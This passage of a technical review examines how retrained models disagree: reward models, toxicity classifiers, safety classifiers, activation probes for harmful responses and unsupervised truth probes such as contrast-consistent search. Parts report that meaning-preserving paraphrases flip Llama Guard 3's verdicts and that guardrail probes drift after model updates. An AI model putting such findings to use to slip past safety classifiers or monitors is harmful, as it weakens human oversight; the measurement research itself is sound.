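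Even a model built to represent a range of opinions gives an imperfect signal of whether people disagree. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model that draws many possible scores for the same answer. Its helpfulness scores fell into separate clusters for 63.2% of answers that people had given both low and high ratings, but also for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point.

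### Majority preference as a target

A developer could reply that the problem is well-posed because "What share of these people prefer A?" has a single answer, even if "Which answer is better?" may not. In the first example that share is 60%, and runs that agree on a gap of 0.41 have then measured something real. Similarly, few people think an election result is meaningless because the voters disagreed.

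This is a good reply when the target is a vote, but the developer then has to choose a voting rule. Majority rule has no winner in the cyclic example, and in the 60–40 example with three answers it selects A while standard reward training selects B. The developer also has to specify whose votes count. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares experts with crowdworkers who judged the same pairs in MultiPref. The two groups often preferred different answers, even when each group was unanimous, yet their votes ranked the six language models under test in the same order. The rankings matched partly because there were so few models. The paper estimates that differences of this size would change the order of a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86. Reward models trained on one group's votes could agree perfectly across seeds and still favour different answers from models trained on the other group's votes.

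## Toxicity classifiers: flips on posts that people agree about

Reward models trained with different seeds can agree about answers that divide people. Researchers can also check whether toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive posts, disagree across seeds about posts that people agree on. They can do this because many collections of posts record the votes of several annotators.

When models with about the same overall accuracy give conflicting verdicts on individual inputs, researchers call this predictive multiplicity. The set of nearly equally good models is a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. A model *h* belongs to the set if its error rate is at most slightly higher than that of a reference model:

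Err(*h*) ≤ (1 + ε) × Err(reference model)

With a reference error of 4% and ε = 0.016, the limit is about 4.06%. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) restricts the term "predictive multiplicity" to models that developers are likely to deploy, and distinguishes it from variance in general. The term doesn't imply a cause, since noise, underdetermination and an ill-posed target can all produce predictive multiplicity.

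### Retraining two popular classifiers

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured this disagreement for two classifiers that anyone can download, both versions of RoBERTa. They retrained one 40 times on 4,601 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech, and the other 20 times on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection. The seed set the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. After discarding runs with too many errors, they had 35 ToxiGen models and 16 Jigsaw models.

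The flip rate, which Gomez and colleagues call arbitrariness, is the share of posts that at least two runs in the set classify differently. Pairwise disagreement is the share that two randomly chosen runs classify differently.

| Test data | Flip rate, ToxiGen models (%) | Pairwise disagreement, ToxiGen models (%) | Flip rate, Jigsaw models (%) | Pairwise disagreement, Jigsaw models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
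| ToxiGen | 28.6 | 6.8 | 15.4 | 4.3 |
| DynaHate | 34.1 | 8.4 | 21.8 | 6.0 |
| Social Bias Frames | 34.4 | 8.7 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| HateXplain | 31.9 | 8.4 | 26.6 | 8.5 |
| All four | 34.2 | 8.3 | 23.9 | 6.9 |

Gomez and colleagues exaggerate the randomness when they compare the ToxiGen models to a judge who decides 34% of cases by flipping a coin. If each run's labels on the same 34% of posts were set by coin flip, two runs would disagree on 17% of all posts, about twice the observed rate. Gomez and colleagues estimate that the typical split on a post whose label flipped was 86% to 14%, or about 30 runs against 5.

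As in the BoolQ experiment, disagreement between runs doesn't reveal the errors they share. On average, the 40 ToxiGen models were right on 85.0% of the ToxiGen test statements, and two of them disagreed on 6.9%. Two runs were therefore both wrong on about 11.6% of statements, more than three-quarters of each run's errors.

All runs of each classifier started from the same pretrained model. The experiments with reward models suggest that pretraining each run separately would have produced more disagreement.

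### Flip rates grow with the number of runs

Suppose a share *p* of all possible runs would give a post the minority verdict. The chance that the post flips in a set of *M* runs is:

P(flip) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M* − *p*^*M*

| Share of runs with the minority verdict | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | 35 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 33% | 51% |
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 99% | more than 99.9% |
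| 50% | 50% | 94% | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

A post on which 98% of runs agree will flip in a third of all sets of 20 runs, although two runs disagree about it only 3.9% of the time. With enough runs, any post whose verdict is not certain will flip. More runs only make the estimate of pairwise disagreement more precise.

The flip rates of the 35 ToxiGen models and the 16 Jigsaw models are therefore not directly comparable. On HateXplain, the ToxiGen models have a higher flip rate (31.9% against 26.6%), but the two groups have practically the same pairwise disagreement. Including the discarded runs raised the flip rate on HateXplain to 32.8% for all 40 ToxiGen models and to 31.6% for all 20 Jigsaw models. Some of that increase may come from the lower quality of the added runs.

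*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that a few models were enough to approximate similar measures well in its experiments on predicting employment. That can happen when most cases are either certain or closely split. The paper adds that the models must reflect every important source of variation, in the data as well as in the training. Retraining also takes a lot of compute. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points to Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less because it makes repeated predictions with one trained model while leaving dropout on. This method may miss solutions that only a separate training run would reach.

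### Comparing the runs with annotators

Gomez and colleagues tested whether the runs were merely reproducing human disagreement by using two further data sets with several annotators per post. They called a post clear if all its annotators agreed and unclear otherwise. The models disagreed with each other more on unclear posts, even though their training labels did not record disagreement between annotators. But the models also disagreed often on clear posts.

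Comparing people with runs in this way gives four possible results:

| | Runs agree | Runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| People agree | The verdict is probably right, unless all the runs share an error | The cause is in the learner: noise or underdetermination |
| People split | The target may be ill-posed, with every run trained to follow one usage | The target may be ill-posed, or the post may be hard to classify |

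When people agree about a post but the runs don't, the runs' disagreement can't be due to the lack of a correct answer. This is the most informative of the four results, but it doesn't separate noise from underdetermination. To separate them, a researcher would have to train on more posts of the same kind and see whether the flips became rarer. The Jigsaw models had about 20 times as much training data as the ToxiGen models and disagreed less on three of the four test sets, but they also started from a different pretrained model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

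If people disagree with each other about a post, and training runs do too, the post may have no correct label. Or the post may be sarcastic or badly written, in which case a careful reader with more context could determine the correct label. Either reason can make human disagreement and run disagreement rise together.

Developers usually train on the majority label, so a post that two of three annotators call toxic gets the same label as one that all three call toxic. Runs can therefore agree on a post that divides people, as reward models do.

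How well this test works depends on the number of annotators. If 20% of readers would judge a post differently from the rest, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52), but 20 annotators will all agree only about 1% of the time. In one of the two data sets that Gomez and colleagues used, each comment had between 8 and 46 annotators. In the other, some posts had only one annotator, so no disagreement was possible. Some of the flips on "clear" posts may therefore be on posts that would divide a larger group.

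### Whether people really disagree

Annotators can also disagree because they are careless, and asking them the same question twice helps measure that. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and had three native speakers of each dialect label them as sexist or not. All three annotators agreed on 65.9% of comments. When annotators saw one of 96 comments a second time, they repeated their earlier label 93.4% of the time on average.

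A rough calculation can assume that each annotator has the same chance *q* of calling a given comment sexist. Two labels then differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and three are not unanimous with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*), which is 1.5 times as large. Annotators changed their own labels 6.6% of the time, so this inconsistency alone would split three annotators on about 10% of comments. They actually split on 34.1%, so most of the disagreement seems to come from lasting differences between them. One Moroccan annotator called 33.2% of comments sexist and another 55.3%, although all nine annotators were at least 95% accurate on test items with clear answers.

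Classifiers made more errors on the comments that divided people. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found the same in HateXplain, where accuracy was more than 22 percentage points lower on disputed posts. Some of this drop is unavoidable because the majority of three people can differ from the majority of all readers. If 60% of all readers would call a comment sexist, a random group of three will reach that verdict only 65% of the time, so even a model that always matches the wider majority will be marked wrong on about 35% of such comments.

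Whether a target is ill-posed also depends on the exact question. In HateXplain, 42.6% of the disagreement between annotators was about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. That disagreement matters to a website with different penalties for the two, but not to one that removes both.

Training classifiers on annotators' disagreement has had mixed results. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained some models to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, and others to predict each annotator's label separately. Neither method reliably identified the comments that divided people. Training on the shares brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on disputed comments, but further from them on unanimous ones.

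Comparing different kinds of models can reveal conflicts that retraining with new seeds doesn't. In this study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of two fine-tuned Arabic models had similar scores (0.799 and 0.771, where 1 is perfect). The fine-tuned models' scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.018 across seeds. But GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag religious advice about modesty, while the fine-tuned models tended to miss implicit sexism.

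### Current safety classifiers

When more capable models disagree, a larger share of the cases seem to be truly ambiguous. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models of early 2026 labelled chatbot conversations according to a long written definition of harm, and they still disagreed 191 times. In most of the disagreements that the researchers checked by hand, the models cited different but real provisions of the definition. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, disagreed more often because it applied the definition superficially. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged too much. For example, it treated scam-baiting, in which people waste a fraudster's time, as help with crime.

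The scores of Qwen Team's safety classifier depend heavily on the policy for such cases. Qwen Team tested a 4-billion-parameter version in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" prompts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 90.9, compared with 75.3 for loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, loose mode did better, with 80.2 against 67.9. Both modes used the same trained model, so retraining with more seeds could not show which mode to use.

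Other flips clearly come from the learner. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested safety classifiers on paraphrases that kept a text's meaning. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, changed its verdict at a rate of 83% for texts it had scored as borderline, 50% for those it had confidently scored as unsafe, and 0.25% for those it had confidently scored as safe. These flips come from rewording rather than from different seeds, but rewording that keeps the meaning should not change the correct answer either.

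### False alarms at a fixed threshold

Ranking metrics can hide differences between runs of a safety classifier. AUROC, the usual metric, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can move some safe texts above a fixed threshold of 0.5.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a detector that reads a language model's activations to identify harmful responses. Across three seeds, which also changed the split between training and validation data, its AUROC for Qwen3-8B's responses on one benchmark averaged 0.984, with a standard deviation of 0.001. But its false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A run one standard deviation above the average would wrongly flag about 28,000 more of every million safe responses than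 an average run. The rate varied less for Llama-3.1-8B on the same benchmark, averaging 2.7% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Updating the language model that a probe reads can cause a larger shift. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) replaced the model while keeping each probe and its threshold fixed. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

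Flip rates based on yes-or-no verdicts, like those of Gomez and colleagues, include flips that occur because the runs rank posts differently and flips that may occur even when the runs rank posts alike, because their cutoffs fall at different points in the ranking. Giving each run its own threshold, chosen to produce the same false-positive rate on safe posts, would remove much of the difference in cutoffs. Any remaining flips would be better evidence that the runs had learned different things.

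### Differences between groups

The ToxiGen models flipped on about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of those attacking women or men. Among the Jigsaw models, the flip rate for racist posts was more than twice that for posts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues regard such gaps as discrimination, because some groups' protection from abuse depends more on chance. But a low flip rate doesn't mean fair treatment, since a group's rate would be zero if every run missed all the abuse aimed at it.

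Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, instead compared errors on posts that mention a sensitive topic with errors on posts that don't. Their measure, the equalized-odds gap, is the larger of two differences between these groups, one in the share of toxic posts caught and the other in the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. For DeBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned on HateXplain, balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while the equalized-odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

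For example, in a set of 1,000 harmless posts, 100 might mention religion. One run wrongly flags 10 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900, a rate of 10% for both groups. Another run wrongly flags 30 and 70, or 30% and 7.8%. Both runs make 100 mistakes, but the gap between the two groups' rates is zero in the first run and 22 points in the second.

Part of the range from 0.11 to 0.30 may be noise. Equalized odds depends on fewer posts than overall accuracy does, and taking the larger of two gaps tends to pick up chance variation. Independent errors on a fixed test set could therefore make some runs look fairer than they are. On the much larger Jigsaw collection, the gap varied by at most about 0.05 across seeds, and it generally kept shrinking with more training data even after accuracy levelled off. This fits the noise explanation but doesn't rule out underdetermination on HateXplain.

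### Arbitrary treatment or a chance to choose

*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two responses to predictive multiplicity, one of which is a concern about arbitrary decisions that it associates with Creel and Hellman. Gomez and colleagues apply this concern to free speech. They argue that restrictions on expression should follow from a rule, so removing a post because of a random seed is wrong even if the verdict is correct. The user can't detect the problem, because the deployed model's verdict doesn't show what another run would have decided.

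The other response is to use multiplicity to find a fairer model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that whenever a model falls short of the best possible accuracy, other models are about equally accurate but make different predictions. One of them is probably less discriminatory than the model a company already has, so the paper concludes that companies should have to look for it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that a model drawn at random from the set may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one.

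The two responses are partly compatible, because a developer who picks a run for its fairness has a reason for the choice. But that reason may have nothing to do with a particular user whose post the chosen run removes and most other runs would have kept. The two aims can also conflict. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Long and colleagues that requiring fairness between groups can make individual predictions more arbitrary.

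The case for choosing one run depends on how good the evidence is that it is really better than the others. If the fairness gap varies between runs mainly because of luck on the test posts, the run with the smallest gap will lose most of its advantage on new posts, as Jordan's most accurate image classifiers did. A developer can check this by choosing a run on one set of posts and measuring its gap on another. Developers could use the same method to select the run with the fewest errors on posts that people agree about, since these posts leave the least doubt about what counts as an error.

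A majority vote among runs reduces arbitrariness without choosing a single run. If 14% of runs would give a post the minority verdict, a vote among five runs produces that verdict only about 2% of the time. If runs are evenly divided on a post, the vote is a coin toss, however many runs take part. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes more targeted repairs, such as adjusting the predictions of pairs of models that disagree about similar cases. It also proposes correcting outliers, which are training labels that none of the good models can reproduce. This makes sense when the label is a mistake, but in toxicity data the label may record how a minority of annotators use the word "toxic", and correcting it would make the runs agree by removing evidence that people disagree.

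## Truth probes trained without labels: runs that find different concepts

A truth probe trained on human labels might learn what people believe, including their mistakes, rather than what the language model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its opposite is false. But many other concepts have opposites too, and which one a run learns can depend on the probe's random starting weights.

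### How contrast-consistent search works

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs the language model on both texts and records its activations. The most obvious difference between the activations comes from one text ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts.

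A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

- consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²
- confidence loss = min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes at least one of the two probabilities towards zero. If *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which is 0.85 here and counts as "yes".

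The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since a perfectly consistent probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, once with each end taken as "true", and kept the higher accuracy.

They hoped that few features of a language model besides truth would satisfy both terms. In their first tests, across five language models and ten data sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This cut the accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

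### Any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let *h* be 1 for questions that have some property and 0 for the rest. The property can be anything, such as mentioning an animal. Now take a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*:

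- The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0.
- The confidence loss is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero.

Neither term can be negative, so no probe has a lower loss. The probe's answer is the average of *h* and 1 − (1 − *h*), which is *h*. It therefore answers "yes" exactly when the question has the property:

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Animal probe: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ |
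|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is ice frozen water? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is ice a metal? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on all four questions, although they give different answers to two of them. This is underdetermination, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because both probes will have zero loss on those too. A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers follow that property. (This proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.)

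The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property from the activations, and even if one can, training may not find that probe. The restriction to linear probes matters less when there are few questions. With 600 questions there are 1,200 activations, and in a layer with 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can usually fit almost any property of those questions, though an arbitrary fit would fail on new ones. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the probe CCS learns depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the language model. The loss gives no reason to expect the probe to track truth, so only experiments can show what the method finds.

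### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 seeds. For CCS, the seed set only the probe's starting weights. Their main language model was Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each contrast pair described a film review as "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. With ordinary prompts, CCS usually found the review's sentiment. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

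The results across seeds now had two peaks. Many runs predicted the added word with 100% accuracy, and others did not find it. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50%, so runs that missed the word did not generally find the sentiment instead. On another data set, where the task is to identify the topic of a short text, some runs found the correct topic and others found the word.

Another experiment used the implicit opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt showed classifying texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the runs predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, and the others predicted the real topic. The runs did relatively well on other topics, so those that followed Alice had not simply failed to learn the task.

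In the experiment with an explicit opinion, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, then stated her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random. The runs no longer split into two groups. They predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment.

The researchers also tested two simpler methods on the difference between the activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and *k*-means sorts them into two groups. Neither uses the logic of negation in its objective.

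| Change to the prompt | CCS runs | PCA and *k*-means |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Split, with many finding the word | Find the word |
| Implicit opinion, on company texts | Split, with almost half following Alice | Find the real topic |
| Explicit opinion | Agree on Alice's opinion | Find Alice's opinion |

In a separate discussion of their results, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues reported that *k*-means on Chinchilla was about as accurate as CCS and always varied much less between seeds. But the random word and the explicit opinion also led *k*-means to the wrong concept, though the implicit opinion did not. A method's stability across seeds therefore doesn't show whether it has found the intended concept.

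### Agreement on the wrong concept

A few runs are usually enough to reveal a split. If half of all runs learn one concept and half learn another, the chance that five runs all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. With the explicit opinion, however, even 50 runs did not reveal a problem.

Agreement between runs is evidence that they have found truth only if they are more likely to agree when they have found truth than when they have found something else. Suppose runs agree 95% of the time when truth is the most prominent feature, and also 95% of the time when someone's opinion is. Their agreement then doesn't change the odds that they found truth rather than opinion.

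Strengthening a distraction can make runs agree more. Suppose a share *s* of runs learns Alice's opinion and the rest learn the review's sentiment. Because her opinion is random, the two conflict on half the reviews, so two randomly chosen runs disagree on *s*(1 − *s*) of reviews on average. This is 0 when no runs learn her opinion, 25% when half do, 9% when one-tenth or nine-tenths do, and 0 when all do. So a researcher who changes a prompt and sees disagreement fall from 25% to 9% can't tell from that alone whether the probes have improved.

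Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. The researcher first reverses all of one run's answers if that improves the match with the other run. If the two runs still conflict on many questions, at least one of them has not learned truth.

A researcher who suspects a particular distraction can test for it without labels. Replacing "Banana" with "Shed" will reverse the answer of a probe that tracks the word, but should not affect one that tracks sentiment. Changing Alice's stated opinion would likewise reveal the problem even if all 50 runs follow her. But the researcher has to know what to change. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a data set whose questions all begin with "What" or "Why", a pattern that a researcher might never notice.

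Even after such a test, the concept may be hard to name. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the explicit-opinion experiment may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, which would produce the same results as representing her beliefs.

The effect also varies between language models. A single statement of Alice's opinion had little effect on probes trained on T5-FLAN-XXL, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. When the prompt repeated her opinion more emphatically, the probes began to follow it, and the runs were split more often than with Chinchilla. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues found that the explicit opinion often distracted probes on other models, but less strongly than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On three models they could not reproduce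 the split over the implicit opinion, and CCS stayed accurate. The experiments therefore show that runs can agree on the wrong concept, but not how often they do so with ordinary prompts.

### Why prominent concepts win

Laurito and colleagues explain why CCS and PCA tend to find the same thing. Let *X* and *Y* be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Subtracting the averages has given both a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is:

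Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*]

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which lets a probe be confident. The last term adds to the variance when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which makes a probe consistent. A direction that scores well on the CCS objective therefore tends to have high variance, which is also what PCA selects for. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Their agreement is weak evidence that either has found truth, even though the methods have different motivations.

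Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each part of the loss in turn. On Amazon product reviews, the full method was 93% accurate, the confidence loss alone 94%, and the consistency loss alone 67%. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation, thus mattered less. They also showed that the confidence loss pushes probes towards the directions in which activations vary most.

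It may seem odd that CCS can find "Banana", since both texts in a pair end with the same word. A probe that simply detected the word would give both texts the same probability, which the loss penalises. Instead, the probe can respond to a combination of the word and the label:

| Added word | Text ending in "positive" | Text ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0 |
| Shed | 0 | 1 |

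Subtracting a separate average for "positive" and "negative" texts does not remove this pattern, because the average is 0.5 in both columns. Laurito and colleagues argue that language models may represent each such combination along its own direction, where a linear probe can find it.

### Random probes and twenty directions

In 2023, Fabien Roger tested how special the directions found by CCS were. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, an open language model, and only data sets on which probes trained with labels were at least 90% accurate. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier data sets, partly because each probe's answers were scored both as given and flipped, and the better score was kept, so accuracy couldn't fall below 50%.

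Roger then trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each with a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 probes. On UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% for the first to 91% for the second. He concluded that there are many truth-like directions, so it could be difficult to identify the one that represents the model's beliefs.

Collin Burns welcomed the experiments but disputed some of the conclusions. He noted that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors to a fifth, and he doubted random probes would do so well on most models and data sets. He also said his team had never claimed to have found a uniquely good direction. He cared about whether the 20 probes gave different answers. Many different boundaries can separate true statements from false ones when the two groups form well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions.

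Burns is right that probes can point in different directions without finding different concepts. Suppose 20 coordinates are each about +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a little noise. Each coordinate gives an accurate probe, and the 20 probes are at right angles to one another but give almost the same answers. Comparing probes' answers on cases where truth and a rival concept conflict would be more informative than comparing their directions.

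Roger also found that removing one direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, reduced the accuracy of later probes to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. But removing this direction makes the two averages equal, which can reduce linear probes to chance accuracy even when two separate concepts each help to predict the label. The result therefore doesn't show how many concepts there are.

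Roger compared ten seeds on a single data set that CCS handled well and found that the directions were fairly similar. He considered a cosine similarity of 0.4 already high, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.03. CCS is therefore not always unstable. Runs can agree when one concept stands out, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with ordinary prompts.

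Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more capable models will have only a few features that a probe could find instead of truth. Such models need to represent what many people and groups believe in order to predict what they will write, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent under negation as the model's own knowledge. The researchers tried to show this by looking for probes that followed the mistaken beliefs of a political group, but they mostly found inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

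### Choosing the run with the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. This requires no labels, and it can help when optimisation fails on some runs, as keeping the best of many random starts does in *k*-means. Suppose 40% of runs find truth and the rest get stuck at solutions with higher loss. The best of ten runs will then find truth 99.4% of the time.

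If a random word has the lowest loss and 60% of runs find it, the same procedure picks the word 99.99% of the time. The first theorem gives no reason to expect truth to have a lower loss than the word, since both losses could in principle reach zero. In practice, a prominent concept may reach a lower loss because a linear probe can more easily be confident when the activations are widely separated.

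Choosing one run also hides disagreement between runs. Farquhar and colleagues saw the two peaks because they reported all 50 seeds. If they had kept only the run with the lowest loss, each experiment would have produced a single probe, with no sign that other runs had learned something else.

The lowest loss on the training questions may also reflect overfitting. Roger found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that gives every text a probability of 0.4. These probes could still be accurate, because averaging *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ often gives the right answer even when one of them is badly wrong.

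### Later attempts to stabilise the probes

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the two activations in each contrast pair, sort these averages into clusters, and normalise each cluster separately. In the example above, all the "Banana" texts that end in "positive" have the value 1, so subtracting their own average changes every value to 0 and the probe can't use the feature. On film reviews with random words added, this raised the average sentiment accuracy of 50 CCS probes from 53% to 77% for the language model Mistral-7B. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, normalising them would remove the information about sentiment too.

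Schouten and Bloem removed the dependence on the seed altogether. Their method finds the direction *n* of length one that makes this sum as negative as possible:

Σᵢ (*n* · *x*ᵢ⁺)(*n* · *x*ᵢ⁻)

Here *x*ᵢ⁺ and *x*ᵢ⁻ are the two activations in pair *i*. The sum is most negative when the activations in each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. This is an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve directly without random starting weights. It gives a ranked list of directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs contrast along it. They compared the top direction with 30 seeds of CCS on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta:

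| Data set | CCS: lowest, median and highest accuracy (%) | Top direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 99, 99, 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94, 94, 94 | 94 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 49, 86, 90 | 82 |
| COPA (likely causes and effects) | 51, 55, 68 | 53 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 46, 50, 61 | 50 |

On data sets where the CCS runs agreed, one eigenvalue was usually much larger than the others. The eigenvalues were closer together on data sets where the runs varied, so several directions fitted the objective almost equally well. Failed optimisation is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the runs disagreed.

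On COPA, the top direction represented whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. For the prompt "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for instance, the two possible effects were "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. The new method's results are repeatable, but here it would return the wrong concept first every time. A researcher could notice the second direction in the list of eigenvalues, but would still have to examine examples or use labels to find out which direction represents truth.

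Other researchers have re-tested CCS with reworded statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, found that both CCS and a probe trained with labels failed to generalise in very basic ways. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, were more optimistic. They applied CCS to 16 language models, using pairs of opposing statements, one harmful and one safe. Their contradiction index is high when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of about 0.77, while 0.92 and 0.14 give about 0.20.

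In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" as a control changed the index by an average of 0.322, while switching between two ways of writing opposing statements changed it by only 0.073. "Not" was almost equally common in harmful and safe statements, so a probe could not have separated them by detecting that word alone. These results are good evidence that the probes responded to negation, but the probes may have tracked social approval rather than truth, since the safe statements were also more acceptable.

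Sadiekh and colleagues averaged the results of ten runs instead of choosing the run with the lowest loss. Averaging makes a measurement more stable, but it can hide that the results fall into two groups. If half the runs are 100% accurate and the other half are 50% accurate, the average is 75%, although no run has that accuracy.

The results of all these methods still depend on the prompt. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims, many of which involve common misconceptions. CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt, 73% when the prompt added an instruction to interpret claims literally, and 76% when it presented the answers as those of a careful professor. Normalising by cluster changed these figures by at most one percentage point. A probe trained with labels was 81% accurate with all three prompts.

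## Probes trained with labels: why runs agree and what varies instead

Labels rule out many of the rival concepts that unsupervised truth probes can find, and repeated runs of a labelled probe often agree almost perfectly. But the usual training objective has only one best solution, so the runs would agree just as well with randomly assigned labels. Researchers therefore have to vary something other than the seed to test whether the probe's direction is real.

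### One lowest point

Researchers often train labelled probes by logistic regression. The probe computes a score *w* · *x* + *b* from an activation *x* and converts it into a probability *p* with the curve σ from the Bradley-Terry model. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, minimise a standard version of the objective:

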